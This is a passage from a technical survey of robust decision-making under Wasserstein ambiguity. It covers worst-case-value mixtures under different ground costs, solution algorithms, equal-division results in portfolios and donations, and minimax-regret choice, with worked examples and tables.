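Wang and colleagues derive the $\ell_1$ result from the decision-maker's side. If the largest weight is $m$, the penalty is $\delta m$ whatever the other weights are, so the best mixture gives $m$ to the top option, $m$ to the next, and so on until less than $m$ is left for the last one. As $m$ moves between $1/(k+1)$ and $1/k$, the worst-case value changes linearly, so its maximum lies at an end of the range, where all the nonzero weights are equal.

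As $p$ grows, the exponent magnifies any difference in excess, and the weight concentrates on the top option. At $\ell_\infty$ all of it stays there (or is divided in any way among options that tie for the top), and $t = \hat r_1 - \delta$. For the running example at radius 4:

| Ground cost | Best mixture | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 7 |
| $\ell_{1.5}$ | (0.61, 0.39, 0, 0) | 6.58 |
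| $\ell_2$ | (0.69, 0.31, 0, 0) | 6.35 |
| $\ell_3$ | (0.81, 0.19, 0, 0) | 6.14 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 |

The third and fourth options get exactly zero weight in every row. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with the softmax rule, common in reinforcement learning, which weights each option in proportion to an exponential of its value and so never drops any option.

### When further options enter

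An option gets weight once the level falls below its estimated value. With the options sorted, option $k+1$ therefore enters when the radius passes

$$\big\|(\hat r - \hat r_{k+1})_+\big\|_p,$$

the cost of lowering every better option to its level. For $\ell_1$ this is a sum of gaps. The second option enters at $10 - 8 = 2$, the third at $5 + 3 = 8$ and the fourth at $9 + 7 + 4 = 20$.

| Ground cost | Second option enters | Third option enters | Fourth option enters |
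|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| $\ell_2$ | 2 | 5.83 | 12.08 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | never | never | never |

For every finite $p$, the second option enters the mixture when the radius reaches the gap between the top two estimates. Below that radius, the value-robust choice includes only the option with the highest estimate.

Under $\ell_2$, a new option's weight rises gradually from zero as the radius grows. At radius 2.2, the second option has a weight of about 8%. Under $\ell_1$, the second option's weight jumps from zero to one half as the radius passes 2. At exactly 2, every mixture of the first two options that puts at least half the weight on the first guarantees 8.

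Although the $\ell_1$ mixture jumps, its guarantee changes continuously with the radius. At radius 2.2, the even split guarantees 7.9 and the first option alone guarantees 7.8. A small error in the radius can therefore change the mixture a lot while changing its worst-case value very little.

The best guarantee falls at the rate $\|\pi\|_{p^*}$ as the radius grows. Under $\ell_1$, this rate is 1 while one option has all the weight, and it drops to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as the second, third and fourth options enter the mixture.

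### Sorting and scanning

For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ a short procedure finds the exact solution:

1. Sort the options from the highest estimate to the lowest, and start with $k = 1$.
2. Compute the level $t_k$ at which lowering the top $k$ values to $t_k$ costs exactly $\delta$.
3. If $k < n$ and $t_k < \hat r_{k+1}$, add one to $k$ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, with $t = t_k$.
4. Compute the weights from $t$.

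For $\ell_1$ the level in step 2 is the formula above. For $\ell_2$ it is

$$t_k = \bar r_k - \sqrt{\frac{\delta^2 - D_k}{k}},$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the mean of the top $k$ estimates and $D_k$ is the sum of their squared deviations from that mean. Running totals of the estimates and their squares are enough to update both.

In the example with $\ell_2$ and radius 4, the first level is $t_1 = 10 - 4 = 6$. The second option's estimate of 8 is above this level, so the option joins the mixture. The next level is $t_2 = 9 - \sqrt{(16-2)/2} \approx 6.35$, which is above the third option's estimate of 5, so the scan stops. The first two estimates exceed this level by 3.65 and 1.65, and dividing these excesses by their sum gives weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

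Kumar and colleagues state the stopping test correctly in their lemma, but their printed pseudocode compares $t_k$ with $\hat r_k$ instead of $\hat r_{k+1}$, so it continues for one option too many. On this example, the printed $\ell_1$ version would return three options and a level of 6.33, when 7 is attainable. The printed $\ell_2$ version would return 6.61, which is more than any mixture can guarantee. Anava and Levy's algorithm uses the correct test.

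Sorting takes time of order $n\log n$, and the scan takes one step for each option that ends up with weight. For $\ell_1$, the sort can be avoided. The equation $\sum_i(\hat r_i - t)_+ = \delta$ also arises when projecting a vector onto a simplex, which means finding the point in the simplex nearest to the vector, and algorithms for that problem have long been studied. *Sparse regular variation* (2019) gives a sorting method with the same level formula and another method that searches around medians and takes linear time on average. *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010) gives a method that takes linear time in the worst case.

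Trusting the estimate still takes less computation, because it only requires finding the largest entry. *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (2021) compares the two kinds of task on the closely related $\ell_1$ ball. Both take time proportional to $n$, but the simpler task was about 100 times faster for large $n$. The difference hardly matters with four thousand options or fewer.

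For other values of $p$ there is usually no formula for the level, but the cost of reaching $t$ falls steadily as $t$ rises, and the solution lies between $\hat r_1 - \delta$ and $\hat r_1$, so we can find it by repeatedly halving that interval. If the interval starts with a width of 4, 19 halvings locate the solution to within 0.00001, and each halving takes one pass through the options.

Speed matters when the problem must be solved many times. Kumar and colleagues study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and picks an action in each, and they must solve a problem of this form for every state in every round of the calculation. They compared running times with those of a method that ignores uncertainty, using randomly generated problems with 50 states and 10 actions. Their exact $\ell_1$ method took 1.2 times as long, their $\ell_2$ method took 2.4 times as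 long, interval halving for $\ell_{10}$ took 41 times as long, and a method built from generic solvers took about 4.9 million times as long.

That last figure overstates the advantage of the closed form. The generic method solved a linear program for the adversary at each step of a numerical search over mixtures. A single program for the whole problem, of the kind described below, would probably be far faster. The results come from only a few runs, but they are still good evidence that this kind of robustness can add almost no computing time.

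### Other limits on the errors

The argument about a common level also works for several other ground costs. With the weighted cost $\sum_i a_i|h_i|$, the level $t$ solves $\sum_i a_i(\hat r_i - t)_+ = \delta$, and the options with estimates above $t$ get weights proportional to $a_i$. In the earlier case where the first estimate deserved half as much trust as the others, the equation is $0.5(10-t) + (8-t) = 4$. The level is 6 and the weights are one third and two thirds, so the earlier mixture that guaranteed 6 was the best available.

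Suppose the total error is at most $\delta$ and no single estimate can be off by more than $b$. The adversary can't push the first option's value below $\hat r_1 - b$, so the best guarantee is the larger of $\hat r_1 - b$ and the $\ell_1$ level. At radius 4 the $\ell_1$ level is 7. If $b$ is less than 3, all the weight should go to the first option, and if it is more than 3, the even split is best.

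If each option instead has its own limit $b_i$ and there is no limit on the total, the adversary uses every limit in full and the penalty is $\sum_i \pi_i b_i$. Choosing the single option with the highest $\hat r_i - b_i$ is then always optimal, so there is no need to mix. With limits of 5, 2, 1 and 1, the reduced values are 5, 6, 4 and 0, so the second option is best. Kumar and colleagues find the same difference in Markov decision processes, where separate limits for each action lead to a fixed choice of action, but a shared limit can make it best to randomise.

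Correlated errors need a different method, because lowering one option's value now affects the cost of lowering another's. With covariance matrix $A$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi \in \Delta_n,\; m}\ \langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - \delta m \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A^{1/2}\pi\|_2 \le m.$$

This is a second-order cone program, which resembles a linear program but also allows limits on the length of a vector. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and a radius of 2, the even split beat the first option alone only when the correlation between the first two errors was below 0.125. The optimal mixture puts some weight on the second option up to a correlation of 0.5. At 0.25, the best weights are 0.79 and 0.21, which guarantee 6.11, compared with 6 for the first option alone and 5.84 for the even split. Comparing only the first option and the even split would therefore wrongly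 suggest that hedging doesn't help at this correlation.

### Adding constraints on the mixture

Decision-makers often can't use the whole simplex. An investor may have to keep each holding below some share, or a committee may have to reserve part of a budget for one group of projects. The scan no longer applies in general, but any linear constraints can simply join the program. For $\ell_1$ the program is

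$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi,\,m}\quad & \langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - \delta m \\
\text{subject to}\quad & 0 \le \pi_i \le m \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad \textstyle\sum_i \pi_i = 1, \\
& \text{and any further linear constraints.}
\end{aligned}$$

At the optimum, $m$ equals the largest weight, because a higher $m$ only lowers the objective. For $\ell_2$, the constraint $\|\pi\|_2 \le m$ replaces $\pi_i \le m$, which again gives a second-order cone program. For $\ell_\infty$, the penalty is constant, so the solution is the permitted mixture with the highest estimated value.

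Suppose no option may have more than 40% of the weight. With $\ell_1$ and radius 4, the best mixture is $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0)$, which guarantees $8.2 - 1.6 = 6.6$. Equal weights on the top three also satisfy the cap but guarantee only 6.33, so equal weights on the top $k$ are no longer optimal once a cap binds.

A similar program handles error sets that don't come from a simple norm. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) limits both the individual errors and their total, with each error measured as a fraction of the score. Written for errors in absolute units, with individual limits $b_i$ and a total limit $B$, the adversary solves

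$$\max_x\ \sum_i \pi_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_i \le b_i, \quad \sum_i x_i \le B.$$

Linear programming duality gives a minimisation with the same optimal value:

$$\min_{\lambda,\,\mu\,\ge\,0}\ B\lambda + \sum_i b_i\mu_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda + \mu_i \ge \pi_i \ \text{ for all } i.$$

The decision-maker subtracts this amount from the estimated value. Subtracting a minimum is the same as maximising the negative, so they can choose $\pi$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ together in one linear program.

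### Checking a solution

A mixture returned by a solver is easy to check, even without knowing how the solver works. Its worst-case value is a lower bound on the best possible guarantee. Any permitted error $h$ gives an upper bound, $\max_i(\hat r_i + h_i)$, because no mixture is worth more than the best option under that error. No other mixture can improve the guarantee by more than the gap between these bounds, so the mixture is optimal if they are equal.

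The natural error to try is the adversary's reply to the mixture. For the $\ell_2$ solution at radius 4, the reply lowers the first value by 3.65 and the second by 1.65, leaving about $(6.35, 6.35, 5, 1)$. No value exceeds the guarantee of 6.35, so the solution passes. For the even split, the reply lowers both values by 2.83, leaving about $(7.17, 5.17, 5, 1)$. The split is then worth 6.17 and the first option 7.17, so more weight on the first option would raise the guarantee. The increase would be less than the full gap of 1 because the adversary would adjust.

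Under $\ell_1$ the check can mislead, because several replies can be equally bad for the mixture. For the even split, one worst-case reply leaves $(6, 8, 5, 1)$, which gives an upper bound of 8 and seems to leave room for improvement over 7. Another leaves $(7, 7, 5, 1)$, which proves that 7 is the best possible. So a gap under $\ell_1$ may only mean that the solver returned a reply that gives a loose bound. Computing the common level directly avoids this problem.

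With extra constraints, the upper bound is the value of the best *permitted* mixture under the error. If the reply leaves values of $(7, 7, 5, 1)$, the best mixture under the 40% cap is worth $0.4\cdot 7 + 0.4\cdot 7 + 0.2\cdot 5 = 6.6$, which matches the guarantee.

*Robust Optimal Contribution Selection* (2024) runs this kind of test on a small breeding problem, where the weights are each animal's contribution to the next generation and the objective also includes a variance penalty. The third of the three candidates is the only female and must contribute half. Ignoring uncertainty gives weights of $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ and an objective of 1.475. The adversary then sets the second and third candidates' values to zero and the first's to 4/3, which lowers the objective to −0.025. All the remaining value is in the one candidate with no weight, so moving weight there should help. The robust solution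 gives that candidate about 0.34, all taken from the second, and raises the worst-case objective to 0.536.

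## What a very large radius recommends

As the radius grows, the estimates have less influence on the choice. Dividing every mixture's worst-case value by $\delta$ leaves their ranking unchanged and gives

$$\frac{\langle \pi, \hat r\rangle}{\delta} - \|\pi\|_*.$$

The first term shrinks towards zero for every mixture, so the value-robust choice tends to the mixture with the smallest penalty. For an $\ell_p$ cost with finite $p$, that mixture gives every option the same weight. In the running example:

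| Radius | Best mixture, $\ell_1$ cost | Best mixture, $\ell_2$ cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | (0.69, 0.31, 0, 0) |
| 10 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0) | (0.48, 0.35, 0.17, 0) |
| 25 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.33, 0.29, 0.23, 0.15) |
| 100 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.270, 0.260, 0.245, 0.225) |

Under $\ell_1$, the mixture is exactly equal once the radius passes 20. Under $\ell_2$, it only approaches equal division as the radius grows. Once every option has some weight, option $i$'s share differs from $1/n$ by about $(\hat r_i - \bar r)/(\sqrt n\,\delta)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean of the estimates. Under $\ell_\infty$, all the weight stays on the first option.

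### The equal-division theorem

*The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2011) proves a more general result for investors who minimise a measure of risk. The weights must sum to one but can be negative, so the investor may sell short. The Wasserstein order and the ground norm share an exponent $p$, which must be finite.

The risk measure must be convex and depend only on the distribution of the portfolio's loss. It must also be one that can be written as a worst-case reweighted average, in which bad outcomes count for more. The worst reweighting must have the same overall size $C$ for every portfolio. Two common measures meet these conditions: the average of the worst fraction of losses (at order 1) and the mean loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation (at order 2).

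The proof has four steps:

1. By Hölder's inequality, moving the distribution a distance $\delta$ changes the risk of a portfolio $\pi$ by at most $C\delta\|\pi\|_{p^*}$.
2. Some distribution at distance $\delta$ raises the risk by exactly this amount. The worst-case risk is therefore the original risk plus $C\delta\|\pi\|_{p^*}$.
3. Among all weights that sum to one, equal weights have the smallest norm, even with short sales.
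4. The original risk doesn't grow with $\delta$. For any other portfolio, there is a radius beyond which equal division has the lower worst-case risk.

The radius in step 4 could differ from one portfolio to the next, so Pflug and colleagues also bound how much better any other portfolio can be than equal division under the original distribution. At order 1, this gives a single radius beyond which equal division is optimal. That radius is $n-1$ times the average total size of the returns, counting only outcomes that affect the risk measure. The same formula gives $3 \cdot 24 = 72$ for the running example, where the exact threshold is 20. Adding 100 to every estimate raises the formula's result to 1,272 but leaves the exact threshold unchanged, so the formula can greatly overestimate the threshold.

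Expected value also satisfies the condition on the risk measure, with $C = 1$. On the simplex, step 2 then gives the dual-norm penalty derived earlier. Equal division at large radii therefore requires worst-case reasoning about distributions, but not risk aversion.

### Evidence from market data

Pflug and colleagues computed optimal portfolios for seven indices, covering American, European, Japanese and Chinese shares, US Treasury bonds, gold and property. They centred the ambiguity set on the empirical distribution of 151 weekly dollar returns from 2007 to 2010. For an investor who minimises the average of the worst losses, equal division became optimal at a radius of 0.026, about a third of the proved bound of 0.0734. For the measure based on the standard deviation, the portfolios quickly approached equal division as the radius grew but apparently never reached it.

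An investor with a few years of data could reasonably choose a radius of 0.026, even though the estimates no longer matter at that radius. Under the $\ell_1$ cost, it allows a total error of 2.6 percentage points in the seven average returns, or about 0.37 points each. If an index's weekly returns have a standard deviation of 3%, the standard error of its average over 151 weeks is already 0.24 points.

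Pflug and Pohl repeated the exercise without short sales, using 260 daily returns from 2016 on six national share indices. As the radius grew, the portfolio's weight in the S&P 500 fell from over half to one sixth. They also studied an investor who knows each asset's own distribution but not how the assets move together. As this uncertainty grew, the portfolio concentrated on a single asset, because in the worst case all the assets fall together and diversifying gives no protection. The advice to diversify therefore depends on uncertainty about each asset's own distribution.

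These two studies show which portfolios the rule selects, but they don't test whether those portfolios do well later. Pflug and colleagues cite other research on that, including a comparison by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal in which no optimised strategy consistently beat equal division. They suggest that equal division succeeds because models are inaccurate, and they don't recommend it in general. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) presents the theorem alongside an explanation that doesn't use worst-case reasoning. Average returns are hard to estimate and optimised portfolios are very sensitive to them, so equal division can beat a portfolio computed from estimates and still be far from the best one.

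Hsieh and Gan (2026), in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, did test later performance. They chose a new portfolio of 475 American stocks and a risk-free asset every month from 2021 to 2025, using the previous month's daily returns and an $\ell_1$ cost. Their measure of performance was the Sharpe ratio, the return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility:

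| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Optimised with no robustness | 0.95 |
| Radius 0.0001 | 0.93 |
| Radius 0.001 | 0.76 |
| Radius 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Radius 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Radius 1 | 0.63 |
| Equal weights, bought and held | 0.63 |

The largest radius performed just like equal weights, as the theorem suggests. A moderate radius performed best, but this is weak evidence for moderate radii, because the ratio rises and falls irregularly and nobody could have known in 2021 which of the five radii would do best. The sample also includes only stocks with complete price records up to 2025, which leaves out companies that failed before then.

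### When values have a lower limit

The equal-division result can fail when values have lower limits. Suppose contracts guarantee that the four options in the running example are worth at least 0, 3, 2 and 0. Under the $\ell_1$ cost, lowering every value to 3 or less takes a total change of $7 + 5 + 2 = 14$. Once the radius exceeds 14, the second option still guarantees 3 and every other mixture guarantees less, so all the weight should go to the second option. Hsieh and Gan prove more generally that when values are confined to a box and the radius exceeds the greatest distance between two points in it, the best choice is the option with the highest lower limit.

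If all the lower limits are equal, every mixture has the same worst case at a large enough radius. With a common limit of zero, equal division is the best choice between radius 20 and radius 24, and beyond 24 the worst case is zero for every mixture. Similarly, when no asset can lose more than 100% of its value, a large enough ball contains the distribution in which every asset loses everything, so equal division is only one of many optimal portfolios. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn nevertheless state that portfolios converge to equal division even in this case.

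### Strategies of minimal norm

*Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2023) extends the result to investors who maximise expected utility over any closed set of permitted portfolios. As the radius grows, the optimal portfolio tends to a permitted portfolio with the smallest norm. The norm is the dual of the one used in the ground cost, so a Euclidean ground cost gives the Euclidean norm.

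Their proof starts from the fact that the worst error points directly against the portfolio, so it reduces wealth in proportion to the portfolio's norm. At large radii this loss outweighs any advantage that one portfolio has over another under the original distribution. The proof requires a concave utility function that does not fall so fast for large losses that every risky portfolio has a worst case of $-\infty$. The function must also either have an upper limit or meet a condition on its growth at extreme gains or losses. Linear utility does neither, so for expected value the result follows from the dual-norm formula instead.

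The limiting portfolio depends on which portfolios are permitted. If the investor must put at least an amount $a$ into risky assets, the limit divides $a$ equally among them. If the investor may keep everything in cash, the limit is to invest nothing, because that portfolio has the smallest norm.

Sass and Westphal (2019), in *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence*, find the same for an investor who trades continuously and is uncertain about average returns. Beyond some level of uncertainty, the investor holds no risky assets, so Sass and Westphal fix the total amount invested to get a more informative answer. If the uncertainty is equal in all directions, the optimal strategy again approaches equal division as uncertainty grows, however volatile the individual assets are.

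### Splitting donations evenly

Some donors have used the equal-division theorem to decide how to give to charity. Suppose a donor is choosing among $n$ charities and is deeply and about equally uncertain how much good each would do. If each extra unit of money does as much good as the last, and gifts to one charity don't affect what the others achieve, the total good is a linear objective. Splitting the money about evenly then approximately maximizes the worst-case expected value. If the donor is much less uncertain about one charity than the rest, the argument no longer applies, and giving everything to that one may be best.

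The argument also applies to people who do nothing because they feel so unsure about the effects of their actions. Keeping the money is one more option, and if its value is as uncertain as that of the others, it should get only an equal share.

Even when the donor can no longer tell the options apart, splitting the money evenly is better than giving it all to a charity picked at random, because for finite $p$ the adversary uses more of the radius to lower many values than to lower one by the same amount. Lowering a single value by $d$ uses $d$ of the radius, while lowering all $n$ values by $d$ uses $n^{1/p}d$. With four charities and a radius of 100, the adversary can lower any one charity's value by 100, but it can lower the value of an even split by only 25 under $\ell_1$ and 50 under $\ell_2$. Lower variance is not a reason to split here, since the donor in this model cares only about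 expected value.

Picking a charity by a fair draw is also a mixture with equal weights, so it has the same worst-case expected value as the even split, as long as the errors can't depend on the result of the draw.

This answer assumes that the errors can't all be large at once. But charities that rely on the same forecast or moral view could all turn out to be worth much less than expected. Under the $\ell_\infty$ cost, the adversary can take 100 off each of the four values, so splitting gives no protection.

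The conclusion about doing nothing also depends on an assumption, because extreme uncertainty supports giving only if the value of doing nothing is uncertain too. If value means the difference that a gift makes, keeping the money is certain to be worth zero. With the running example's estimated values for the four charities, the best division under $\ell_1$ guarantees a positive value up to radius 24. Beyond that, every gift has a negative worst case, so the rule recommends keeping all the money, just as Carassus and Wiesel's investor holds only cash.

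### When some estimates are more reliable

Under the weighted cost $\sum_i a_i|h_i|$, each option $i$ in the best mixture has a share proportional to $a_i$, and at a large radius the mixture includes every option. If the first of four estimates deserves half as much trust as each of the others, the limiting shares are 1/7 for the first option and 2/7 for each of the others.

With a diagonal covariance-scaled cost, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error in estimate $i$, the penalty is $\delta\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\pi_i^2}$. As $\delta$ grows, the optimal weights approach values proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. If there are four options and the first error has twice the standard deviation of the others, the first option's limiting weight is 1/13 and each of the others' is 4/13.

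Both are cases of one rule. If the ground cost is the $\ell_p$ norm of the scaled errors $a_i h_i$, the limiting weights are proportional to $a_i^p$. Doubling an option's uncertainty halves its weight relative to the others under $\ell_1$ and quarters it under $\ell_2$. A higher $p$ puts more of the weight on the most reliable option.

*Keynes Meets Markowitz*, by Boyle, Garlappi and colleagues, uses differences in ambiguity to reconcile Keynes's preference for holding a few familiar assets with Markowitz's preference for spreading money widely. Its model treats familiarity as low ambiguity and includes both views as special cases.

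### Listing an option twice

Equal division depends on how the decision-maker lists the options. With two options, each gets half the weight at a large radius. If the first is listed twice, each of the three entries gets a third, so the first option's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3 although the option itself has not changed. Pflug and colleagues describe the same pattern in experiments by Benartzi and Thaler, where people who were offered more share funds for their pensions put more money into shares.

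Duplicate options also cause problems at moderate radii. In the running example at radius 4 under $\ell_1$, the even split between the first two options guarantees 7. If the list includes a second copy of the first option, putting half the weight on each copy appears to guarantee 8, but this puts all the weight on the first option, which guarantees only 6.

In *Properties of the most diversified portfolio*, Choueifaty, Froidure and Reynier propose invariance properties that any unbiased method of building a portfolio should have. One is that duplicating an asset should not change the portfolio. Value-robust choice can satisfy this, but only if the ground cost treats the copies' errors as a single error.

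Correcting for the duplication requires both forcing the copies' errors to be equal and counting their shared error only once in the cost. Under the ordinary $\ell_1$ cost, a fall of $d$ in both copies' values still has cost $2d$, so the duplicated option looks twice as reliable as the other and again gets 2/3. When the shared error is counted once, the penalty depends on the copies' combined weight, and the first option's limiting share returns to 1/2.

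For options that are similar but not identical, a covariance matrix gives results in between. Suppose all three errors have the same standard deviation, and the errors of the two similar options have correlation $\rho$ with each other and none with the third. At a large radius, the two similar options together get

$$\frac{2}{3+\rho}.$$

This is 2/3 when their errors are uncorrelated, 0.57 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.51 at 0.9.

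If the correlations are unknown, the group cost described earlier is a rougher remedy. For a donor choosing among three malaria charities and one animal charity, equal division gives the malaria charities three quarters of the money. If the donor groups the malaria charities and counts only the largest error in each group, those charities together get half at a large radius. The estimates still determine the split within the group, so the malaria charity with the highest estimated value gets that entire half.

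## Minimising regret instead of worst-case value

At a large radius, the value-robust rule ignores the estimates, or keeps all the money in cash if that is allowed, because it judges a mixture only by its worst-case value. Leonard Savage proposed a different test in 1951. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) describes it as a response to the apparent conservatism of Wald's worst-case rule. Savage compared each decision with the best one available in the same circumstances. The shortfall is the decision's regret, and his rule picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest.

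### The newsvendor example

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, illustrate the difference with a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1, sells them at 2, and must order before knowing demand. The estimated demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, which they approximate with 1,000 draws. The ambiguity set is an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 10 around those draws.

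| What the newsvendor optimises | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit in the ball | Highest expected profit in the ball | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit under the sample | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

An unsold paper costs only 0.1, while a missed sale costs 1.9. A newsvendor who maximises worst-case expected profit still prepares for low demand and orders fewer papers than would be optimal for the sample. This raises worst-case expected profit by only 0.21 but raises the largest regret by 2.75. A newsvendor who minimises the largest regret orders more. Compared with the value-robust order, this lowers worst-case expected profit by 1.02 and the largest regret by 5.72.

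Sanabria (2026), in *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster*, gives another reason to minimise the largest regret instead of maximising worst-case value: a disaster may bring losses that no decision could have avoided. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8 in calm weather and 10 and 11 in a storm, and the decision-maker doesn't know which weather to expect. Maximising worst-case value puts all the weight on the first option, which guarantees 10. Now suppose the storm also costs 110 whatever the decision, so that the options are worth −100 and −99 in a storm. The storm is now the worst case for every mixture, so maximising worst-case value puts all the weight on the second option. Minimising the largest regret puts two thirds of the weight on the first option and one third on the second in both versions, because regret compares decisions in the same weather and the common loss cancels.

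Sanabria proves that a large enough common cost can make a worst-case planner choose as if one particular distribution were known to be true. In emergency-service data for the storm Ida, the regret-based plan sent more units than the sample-based plan to the boroughs with the most calls, and cost less. That is one event, so it shows little about how often the method helps.

### Ex-ante and ex-post regret

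The best alternative can mean two things when the objective vector is random. Ex-ante regret compares a mixture with the best mixture for the same distribution:

$$\max_i \mathbb{E}_P[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_P[\langle \pi, r\rangle].$$

Ex-post regret compares it with the best option for each realised objective vector, and then averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max_i r_i - \langle \pi, r\rangle\big].$$

The second is never smaller, by the same inequality that produces the optimizer's curse. For a fixed distribution $P$, it exceeds the first by $\mathbb{E}_P[\max_i r_i] - \max_i \mathbb{E}_P[r_i]$, the expected value of seeing the outcome before choosing. This difference doesn't depend on the mixture.

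Suppose half of a population assigns four options the values $(10, 8, 5, 1)$ and the other half assigns them $(8, 10, 5, 1)$. The first two options both average 9, so choosing the first has an ex-ante regret of zero. Its ex-post regret is 1, because half the people would have preferred the second option by 2. If one choice has to serve everybody, no mixture of options can reduce the ex-post regret below 1, even when the decision-maker knows the distribution exactly.

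Ex-ante regret therefore measures the loss from not knowing the distribution, and ex-post regret also includes the loss from not knowing the outcome. Wang and colleagues use the ex-ante form because a language model's policy is fixed before anyone knows which user will judge the answer. Below, "the regret choice" means the mixture with the smallest worst-case ex-ante regret.

### The worst-case ex-ante regret of a mixture

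Ex-ante regret depends on $P$ only through the average objective vector, and the averages available in a Wasserstein ball are the vectors $\hat r + h$ with $\|h\| \le \delta$. The worst case is therefore

$$\max_{\|h\|\le\delta}\ \max_{\beta\in\Delta_n}\ \langle \beta-\pi,\ \hat r + h\rangle \;=\; \max_{\beta\in\Delta_n}\big\{\langle \beta-\pi, \hat r\rangle + \delta\,\|\beta-\pi\|_*\big\},$$

where $\beta$ is the alternative mixture. The equality swaps the two maxima and applies the definition of the dual norm. The expression in braces is convex in $\beta$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the simplex. With $e_i$ for the mixture that puts all the weight on option $i$, and an $\ell_p$ ground cost, the worst-case regret is

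$$\max_i\big\{\hat r_i - \langle \pi, \hat r\rangle + \delta\,\|e_i-\pi\|_{p^*}\big\}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove this for a point-mass centre. As with worst-case value, the derivation works for any centre and any Wasserstein order, and the result depends on the centre only through its average.

Under the $\ell_1$ cost, $\|e_i - \pi\|_\infty = 1 - \pi_i$, the weight that the mixture does not give to option $i$. The adversary raises the value of a single option that does not have all the weight. In the running example, at radius 4, putting all the weight on the first option gives a worst-case regret of 2, which occurs when the second is worth 12 instead of 8. The even split has a worst-case regret of 3, which occurs when the first option is worth 14 and the split is therefore worth 11.

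| Mixture | Estimated value | Worst-case value | Worst-case ex-ante regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) | 9.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The value-robust choice has the largest regret of the three, larger even than that of the choice that trusts the estimate completely. The mixture $(0.75, 0.25, 0, 0)$ has the smallest regret of all mixtures. Its regret is 1.5 whether the adversary raises the value of the first option or the second, and shifting weight between them in either direction would increase the regret in one of those cases. If the true average vector lies in the ball, this mixture falls at most 1.5 short of the best option.

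Adding the same amount to every value leaves regret unchanged, since the entries of $e_i - \pi$ sum to zero. Regret therefore suits scores learned from comparisons, because the overall level of such scores is arbitrary.

A decision-maker who is sure that no estimate is too low can also exclude errors that raise a value. Under $\ell_1$, the term for option $i$ then contains $\delta$ times the largest weight on any other option, instead of $\delta$ times their total weight. This lowers the regret of mixtures that use more than two options, but doesn't affect the three mixtures in the table, which use at most two.

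### The water-filling rule

Wang and colleagues solve the $\ell_1$ problem exactly. The worst-case regret is

$$\delta + \max_i(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \langle \pi, \hat r\rangle,$$

so the aim is to keep the largest of the numbers $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ low without giving up much estimated value. To bring all of them down to a level $t$, each option needs a weight of at least $(\hat r_i - t)_+/\delta$. Any weight left over should go to the top option, where it earns the most. With the options sorted from best to worst, the solution is

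$$\pi_i = \frac{(\hat r_i - t^*)_+}{\delta}\ \text{ for } i \ge 2, \qquad \pi_1 = 1 - \sum_{i\ge2}\pi_i .$$

Two conditions determine $t^*$. The required weights can't sum to more than one, so $t^*$ can't be lower than the level $t_0$ at which

$$\sum_i(\hat r_i - t_0)_+ = \delta.$$

Lowering the level also has to be worthwhile. Reducing $t$ by one unit lowers the maximum by one, but it moves $1/\delta$ of the weight from the top option to each of the others above the level. This costs the sum of their gaps to the top option, divided by $\delta$. So $t^*$ is the lowest level, no lower than $t_0$, at which the options above it satisfy

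$$\sum_{i:\,\hat r_i > t^*}(\hat r_1 - \hat r_i) \le \delta.$$

At radius 4 in the running example, $(10-t)+(8-t)=4$ gives $t_0 = 7$. The only gap is 2, which is less than 4, so $t^* = 7$. The second option gets $(8-7)/4 = 0.25$ and the first gets 0.75.

The level of 7 is also the guarantee of the $\ell_1$ value-robust choice, since both problems have the same equation for $t_0$. The value-robust choice gives equal weight to every option above that level, whereas the regret choice, if $t^* = t_0$, weights each of these options in proportion to its excess over that level. In that case the regret choice is also the point of the simplex nearest to $\hat r/\delta$ in Euclidean distance.

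The second condition matters when several options have estimates well below the highest. For estimates $(10, 5, 5)$ and radius 7, $t_0$ is about 4.33. Going down to that level would put a weight of about 0.10 on each of the two lower options, and the worst-case regret would be 2.29. But the gaps between the first option and the other two sum to 10, which is more than 7, so the rule stops at a level of 5. All the weight stays on the first option, and the worst-case regret is 2.

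Once every option has weight and $t^* = t_0$, the rule becomes

$$\pi_i = \frac1n + \frac{\hat r_i - \bar r}{\delta},$$

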